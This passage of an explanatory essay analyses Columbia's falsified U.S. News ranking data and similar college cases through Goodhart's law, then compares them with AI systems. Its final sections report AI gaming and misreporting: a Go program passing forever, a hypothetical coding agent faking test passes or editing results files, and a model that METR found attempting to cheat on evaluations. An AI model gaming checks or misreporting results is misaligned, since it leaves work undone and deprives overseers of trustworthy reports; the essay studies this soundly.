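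The amount is weak evidence of how much harm the false figures did. To measure that harm, a court would need to know how much the figures had raised Columbia's rank and how much the higher rank had raised what students paid. The fall to 18th does not show how much the false figures had raised the rank. The research on rankings and applications by Luca and Smith and by Meyer and colleagues concerns demand, not tuition.

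A jury in Los Angeles may soon have to answer similar questions about the University of Southern California. More than 2,000 former online students of its Rossier School of Education allege that the university gave U.S. News false data for years to push the school into the top ten, then used the rank to sell online degrees. The trial starts on 8 December 2026, according to *USC Heads To Trial Over Claims It Faked Rankings* (Farrington, 2026). An outside review for USC by the law firm Jones Day found that Rossier had misreported data on its doctoral programmes "from at least 2013 to 2021". USC denies that this harmed the students, and the jury has to decide whether it cost them money.

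The harshest penalty in any of these cases went to a former dean of Temple University's business school in Philadelphia, who had submitted false data that helped its online MBA reach 1st place. In 2022 a court sentenced him to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to Higher Ed Dive and BestColleges. Columbia's case never came close to such a sentence. In the Temple case, prosecutors had evidence that a particular person had falsified the data, but nobody has publicly identified who produced Columbia's figures.

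### Columbia withdraws

On 6 June 2023, after its review was over, Columbia announced that its undergraduate schools would no longer submit data to U.S. News. In Columbia University's *Announcement From the University Regarding U.S. News and World Report’s Undergraduate Survey* (2023), the provost and three deans objected to the "outsized influence" of rankings on applicants and to reducing a university to a set of data categories. They also argued that a single submission could not adequately represent Columbia's three undergraduate schools, and mentioned the coming Supreme Court decision on affirmative action, which they thought might change admissions everywhere.

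Most of these objections would also have applied in 2021, when Columbia submitted its data and celebrated 2nd place. By the time Columbia withdrew, its law, medical and nursing schools had already pulled out of their own rankings, and a few colleges, including Bard and Colorado College, had rejected the undergraduate ranking, which made withdrawing easier to defend. The announcement left room for a return, since Columbia promised to keep watching what U.S. News and similar publishers did.

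Applicants lost little by the decision, because Columbia continued to publish Common Data Sets, which it said contained "virtually the same data" that U.S. News would have received. Anyone can now look up the class sizes that Thaddeus had to reconstruct from archived web pages.

Columbia also continued to use outside reviewers. Ankura reviewed the first data sets, and a firm that Columbia did not name reviewed the next ones. Outside review makes a repeat of the old errors less likely, but the university still chooses the reviewer and decides what to publish about the findings.

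U.S. News could easily rank Columbia without the university's help. Kelchen told Higher Ed Dive that the withdrawal was "not that big of a deal" because U.S. News was already moving away from data supplied by colleges.

### The new formula

U.S. News had announced that move on 19 May 2023, less than three weeks before Columbia withdrew. BestColleges' *U.S. News Adjusts Rankings Methodology, Emphasizes Diversity* describes some of the measures it dropped as ones that universities had found easy to manipulate. An analysis that Wake Forest University (2023) prepared for its faculty senate lists five that disappeared from the 2024 edition:

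- class size
- the share of faculty with terminal degrees
- alumni giving
- high school class standing
- the share of graduates with federal debt

Together they had made up 18% of the 2022 formula, and they included both indicators that Columbia admitted misreporting. U.S. News presented the change as a shift towards success in graduating students from different backgrounds, not as a response to Columbia, although Kelchen connects the publication's move away from the Common Data Set with the scandal. New measures drawn from the College Scorecard included the share of graduates earning more than $32,000 a year and the graduation rate of students who were the first in their families to attend college. Research citations, based on data from the publisher Elsevier, added another 4% for National Universities.

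Removing class size made the ranking harder to falsify but eliminated one of the few measures of what happens in a classroom. A university that really does have small classes no longer gets direct credit for them. Wake Forest noted in its analysis that it had typically done well on several of the dropped measures.

The new formula still used self-reported data. U.S. News relied mainly on the Common Data Set for faculty salaries, the share of full-time faculty and the student-faculty ratio, and used IPEDS for universities that didn't respond. For full-time faculty, the IPEDS figures were a year older and covered a broader group, including part-time staff in university hospitals. At Columbia, two such counts had once produced full-time shares of 96.5% and 74.1%. Kelchen expected universities to work out whether responding would give them a better result and to choose accordingly, which they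 could do without misreporting anything.

The reputation survey kept its 20% weight in the ranking, but U.S. News no longer counted the ratings that universities gave others if they did not submit their own statistics. Those universities' own reputation scores were unaffected.

U.S. News changed the formula again for the 2027 edition, published in September 2026, replacing graduate debt with a measure of earnings by major. MIT took 1st place from Princeton, which had held it for 15 years. The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot on U.S. News ranking* (2026) linked the change at the top to the new measure.

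Columbia rose from 18th to a tie for 12th, but this rise is no better a measure of its teaching than the earlier fall was, because the two editions use very different formulas. The new rank also doesn't show whether Columbia has started submitting data again, because U.S. News ranks even colleges that send it nothing, as Morse pointed out in 2022 in a Chronicle of Higher Education report that TaxProf Blog excerpted.

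## What kind of Goodhart failure this was, and how it compares with AI systems

### Two links between teaching and a score

A reported class-size figure tells an applicant something about teaching only if small classes go with good teaching and the university has counted its classes correctly. Call the relation between teaching and the true class sizes the proxy link, and the relation between the true class sizes and the reported ones the reporting link. If $G$ is the quality of teaching, $M$ the true value of an indicator and $R$ the reported value, all on a common scale, the total error is

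$$R - G = \underbrace{(M - G)}_{\text{proxy link}} + \underbrace{(R - M)}_{\text{reporting link}}$$

Goodhart's law is usually about the proxy link, which connects a measure to the quality it stands for. The imaginary university that merged ten lectures into five reported its classes accurately, but its figures improved while its teaching got worse. Columbia's admitted errors broke the reporting link, which connects a school's actual figures to the ones it gives U.S. News, and they didn't change the size of its classes.

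Some of the other disputed figures are harder to classify. The graduation rate followed U.S. News's rules, so any weakness from omitting transfer students lies in the proxy link. The $3.1 billion reported for instruction could be a failure of either link, because it is unsettled whether the government's rules allow a university to count patient care as instruction. If they do, Columbia reported a true value that is a poor measure of teaching; otherwise, it reported a false value.

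### Which variants fit

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing "a collapse of the statistical relationship" between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four variants:

- Regressional: picking whatever scores highest on an imperfect proxy also picks out errors in the proxy.
- Extremal: pushing the proxy to extreme values leads into territory where its old relation to the goal no longer holds.
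- Causal: the person steering by the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks its connection with the goal.
- Adversarial: somebody else, with different goals, breaks the connection.

The regressional variant explains part of the Columbia case. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, illustrates this variant with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. When schools are ranked by reported figures, those with mistakes in their favour tend to end up near the top, even if everyone reports honestly. Thaddeus looked into Columbia because it had reached 2nd place, which makes it a little less suspicious that all the errors he found were in its favour.

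*Embedded Agency* suggests that this variant is the easiest to correct, using Bayes' rule. Suppose that universities' true shares of small classes vary around 48% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and that honest mistakes have a standard deviation of 5 points. If both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate for a university that reports 82.5% is

$$48 + \frac{12^2}{12^2 + 5^2}\,(82.5 - 48) \approx 77.4$$

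With these invented numbers, the average overstatement would be about 5 points, while Columbia's was at least 15. Honest mistakes would typically produce a gap that large only if they varied about as much as the universities' true figures did.

The extremal variant does not fit, because Columbia's real class sizes were never extreme. Thaddeus's estimate of the share of small classes, 62.7% to 66.9%, is a little below the shares U.S. News gave for Stanford (68.6%) and MIT (70.1%). Only the reported figure was unusual. Thaddeus found just four of the 392 National Universities with a higher one: Gallaudet, Wilmington, Touro and Cardinal Stritch, none in the top 100.

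Under the causal variant, Manheim and Garrabrant describe something very close to Columbia's errors, which they call metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without anyone learning more. But they count this as causal only if the teacher is also the one using the grades to guide decisions. If the teacher answers to somebody else, the case is adversarial, as Columbia's would be, since U.S. News set the measure.

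One adversarial pattern is known as the cobra effect, after a story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Someone with an incentive to raise a measure finds a way to do it that doesn't advance the goal. This would describe Columbia well if someone there chose figures because they made the university look better. If an office just kept using an outdated method, nobody was optimising anything, and U.S. News rewarded an ordinary mistake. The best-fitting variant therefore depends on whether someone chose the figures for that reason, which Columbia has never made public.

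A single university's false figure also cannot destroy a statistical relationship across 392 universities. The student-faculty ratio is a better candidate for that kind of breakdown, because the leading universities appear to have lowered theirs by leaving out graduate students, while many others counted them. A low ratio then partly reflected whether a university had departed from the Common Data Set's instructions.

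### Misreporting without a known motive

Goodhart's law in its narrow sense concerns real relationships that break under pressure, so it mostly does not apply to Columbia, which reported some wrong numbers. Campbell's law also covers corrupted measures, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant place it under the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

The newsletter Admint's *Columbia plummets* attributes Columbia's fall in the rankings to its "succumbing to Goodhart's Law". The blog Experimental History describes college rankings as a Goodhart situation, but it distinguishes legal tricks from cheating and says Columbia cheated. Both "gaming" and "cheating" imply intent, which nobody has shown.

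Campbell's law can apply even if no one meant to falsify the data. If staff rechecked only the disappointing figures, pressure from the ranking determined which mistakes survived. The two incompatible counts of part-time faculty fit this account, since U.S. News received the flattering one, but they fit deliberate falsification just as well. To tell which happened, one would need to see the working papers or talk to the people who prepared them.

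### Colleges that changed what they did

Clemson University in South Carolina is a clearer example of a broken link between a proxy and what it is meant to measure. In 2009 Catherine Watt, a former head of its institutional research office, told a conference how Clemson had climbed from 38th to 22nd among public research universities since 2001. Inside Higher Ed reported that the easiest changes involved class size. Clemson tried to bring sections of 20 to 25 students down to 18 or 19, but would let a class of 55 grow to 70. Watt called it "manipulation around the edges".

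Suppose a college has three sections of 24 students and a lecture of 55. It caps the sections at 19 and moves the 15 displaced students into the lecture, which grows to 70:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Classes with 50 or more | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Average size per class | 31.75 | 31.75 |
| Average class size that a student experiences | 37 | 47 |

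The last row weights each class by the number of students in it. The college's reported figures are true and much better than before, even though it has hired no one and its typical student now sits in a bigger class.

Clemson's other results may reflect real improvement. First-year retention rose from 82% to 89% and the graduation rate from 72% to 78%, and Watt said that many of the changes had helped students. But Clemson had also more or less stopped admitting full-time freshmen from outside the top third of their high school classes, so the gains may have come from better-prepared students rather than better teaching.

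Clemson disputed Watt's account, calling the reported statements "outrageous" and denying that rankings drove all its decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Clemson president gives low grade to other schools*. Watt complained that the coverage had missed the point of her talk, Pope (2009) reported in the AP story *Clemson official*.

Richard Freeland became president of Northeastern University in Boston in 1996, when it ranked 162nd. He told a journalist, whom WBUR (2014) interviewed, that he doubted Northeastern could survive a poor rank at the tuition it charged. His researchers reverse-engineered the U.S. News formula. In Boston Magazine's *How to Game the College Rankings* (2014), which the website GSRA reposted, Freeland himself said that "we lowered our caps on a lot of our classes to 19".

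Northeastern also hired faculty to reduce class sizes and built dormitories, partly because students who live on campus are more likely to stay. It reached 98th place in 2006. Some of its climb therefore reflects real spending on things students use, but the rank alone can't show how much.

A later Northeastern programme more closely resembles the issue of Columbia's transfer students. From 2007 it invited some applicants with lower grades and test scores to spend their first semester abroad and arrive on campus in the spring. U.S. News collected no data on spring entrants, so their scores did not count. Its editor, Brian Kelly, conceded to Boston Magazine that this was possibly "a gaming window".

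Thaddeus suspects that something similar happened at Columbia, though he writes that cause and effect are "difficult to prove but easy to imagine". Because U.S. News ignored transfer students' results, Columbia could admit more of them and give them less financial aid without hurting its rank. Transfer students also brought in tuition, which gave Columbia a reason to admit them regardless of the ranking. Graduation and retention made up 20% of the ranking formula in 2011 and 35% in the 2022 edition, so one could check whether the number of transfer students changed over the same period. Thaddeus does not make that comparison, and a rise in transfer enrollment would still not prove that the ranking caused it.

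The broadest evidence on how institutions respond comes from law schools, which U.S. News ranks separately. *Engines of Anxiety*, by the sociologists Wendy Nelson Espeland and Michael Sauder, draws on more than 200 anonymous interviews with admissions officers, deans and others. According to GSRA (2016), they found that the rankings led officials to obsess about their schools' positions and about test scores, which they saw as the fastest way to move up. Anonymity makes what the officials admitted more believable, but interviews can't establish how much the rankings changed what students learned.

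Rankings can also become more accurate because people act on them. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) found that a law school's rank affected who applied and enrolled. For some schools, this changed the student body and therefore the next rank, so small differences that began as statistical noise could become real. In that case, the link between rank and student quality gets stronger under pressure, the opposite of what Goodhart's law predicts, although the ranking has created the difference it appears to measure.

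### The same two links in AI systems

AI researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets its literal objective but misses the purpose behind it. If the system learns from a reward, they also call this reward hacking. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) mentions a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when the rules allowed it. This is a failure of the proxy link, like Clemson's class of 70.

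Reward tampering means that a system changes the measurement or report of its success instead of improving its performance. A coding agent told to make a program pass a set of tests could game the specification by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The tests would really pass, but the program would be useless for anything else. If the agent instead edited the results file so that failed tests appeared as passes, it would be tampering with the report. Columbia's false class-size figure has the same structure as this second case, whatever the reason for it.

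*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applied Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law to reward models. These models predict how people would rate an AI system's answers, and the predicted rating serves as a proxy for quality. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and a system trained against it will produce longer answers that are no better. The paper set aside the adversarial variant because models in 2022 were not capable enough to manipulate the measure used to judge them.

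By 2026 cheating could decide the outcome of a test. The evaluator METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The result depended on what METR did with the runs in which the model tried to cheat:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
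|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR warned that all of these estimates were very uncertain, and that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), OpenAI also acknowledged in its own report that the model sometimes cheats.

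U.S. News faced much the same choice with Columbia. The university ranked 2nd when U.S. News accepted the suspect figures and 18th when it replaced them with other data and low assigned values. In both cases, the published result partly reflects how the evaluator handled data it did not trust, though METR, unlike U.S. News, printed the alternatives side by side.

Companies can also distort a measure even when their models don't cheat. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The study used data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

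Choosing the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if every vote is genuine. If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Actual versions differ in quality, so part of a top score may reflect real quality. Watt described a comparable practice at Clemson, which she said ran "multiple definitions" of its finances to see which looked best.

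Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena data helps. When they raised its share of a model's training data from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This suggests that a company can improve its score by training for the Arena's particular mix of questions, though such a test doesn't measure how much the model improved elsewhere. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

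Luck alone can mislead readers of a leaderboard. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated how much of each model's score on 14 benchmarks was due to the selection effect of its rank. The correction for the top model exceeded one percentage point on 7 benchmarks, and on 12 the data did not show a single clear leader. This is the regressional variant again, and it resembles the finding that a two-place move near the top of the U.S. News ranking is usually noise.

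### Where the comparison breaks down

Comparisons between Columbia and AI systems seem uncommon. Thomas and Uminsky make a similar comparison, using cases from outside AI such as teachers who altered test scores and English hospitals under pressure to shorten emergency waits. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Some hospitals also kept patients queuing in ambulances. The same waiting-time target seems to have encouraged both inaccurate reporting and ways of meeting the target without seeing patients sooner.

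Motive means something different for an AI system than for Columbia. An investigator could ask Columbia's staff what they knew and read their emails. An AI system may exploit a flaw simply because training reinforced whatever scored well, so its behaviour alone does not show that it intended to deceive anyone. The companies that selected their best Arena scores are closer to Columbia in this respect, because people made those decisions.

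Legal liability also falls on people and institutions, as in Columbia's settlement and the Temple dean's sentence. Nobody can fine or imprison a model, so any legal deterrent has to apply to the company that builds or uses it.

The pressure to improve the measure is usually much stronger in AI. Northeastern took about ten years to climb 64 places, with one new set of results a year. Training repeatedly adjusts a model to improve a numerical score, so the measure is the target from the start, as Thomas and Uminsky point out. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter more as optimisation becomes more powerful. Colleges may leave a flaw in a ranking unexploited for years because exploiting it would cost money or embarrass the faculty. Neither constraint applies to a training process unless its designers build in an equivalent.

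Thaddeus could check Columbia's figures because the university kept records for other purposes, such as course listings for students, accounts for auditors and filings for the government. AI evaluators often have to create their own records by logging what a model does during a test. Outsiders may have less data to work with. To study the Arena, Singh and colleagues supplemented the published data with about 5,800 contests they had collected from the website themselves, much as Thaddeus had turned to archived web pages.
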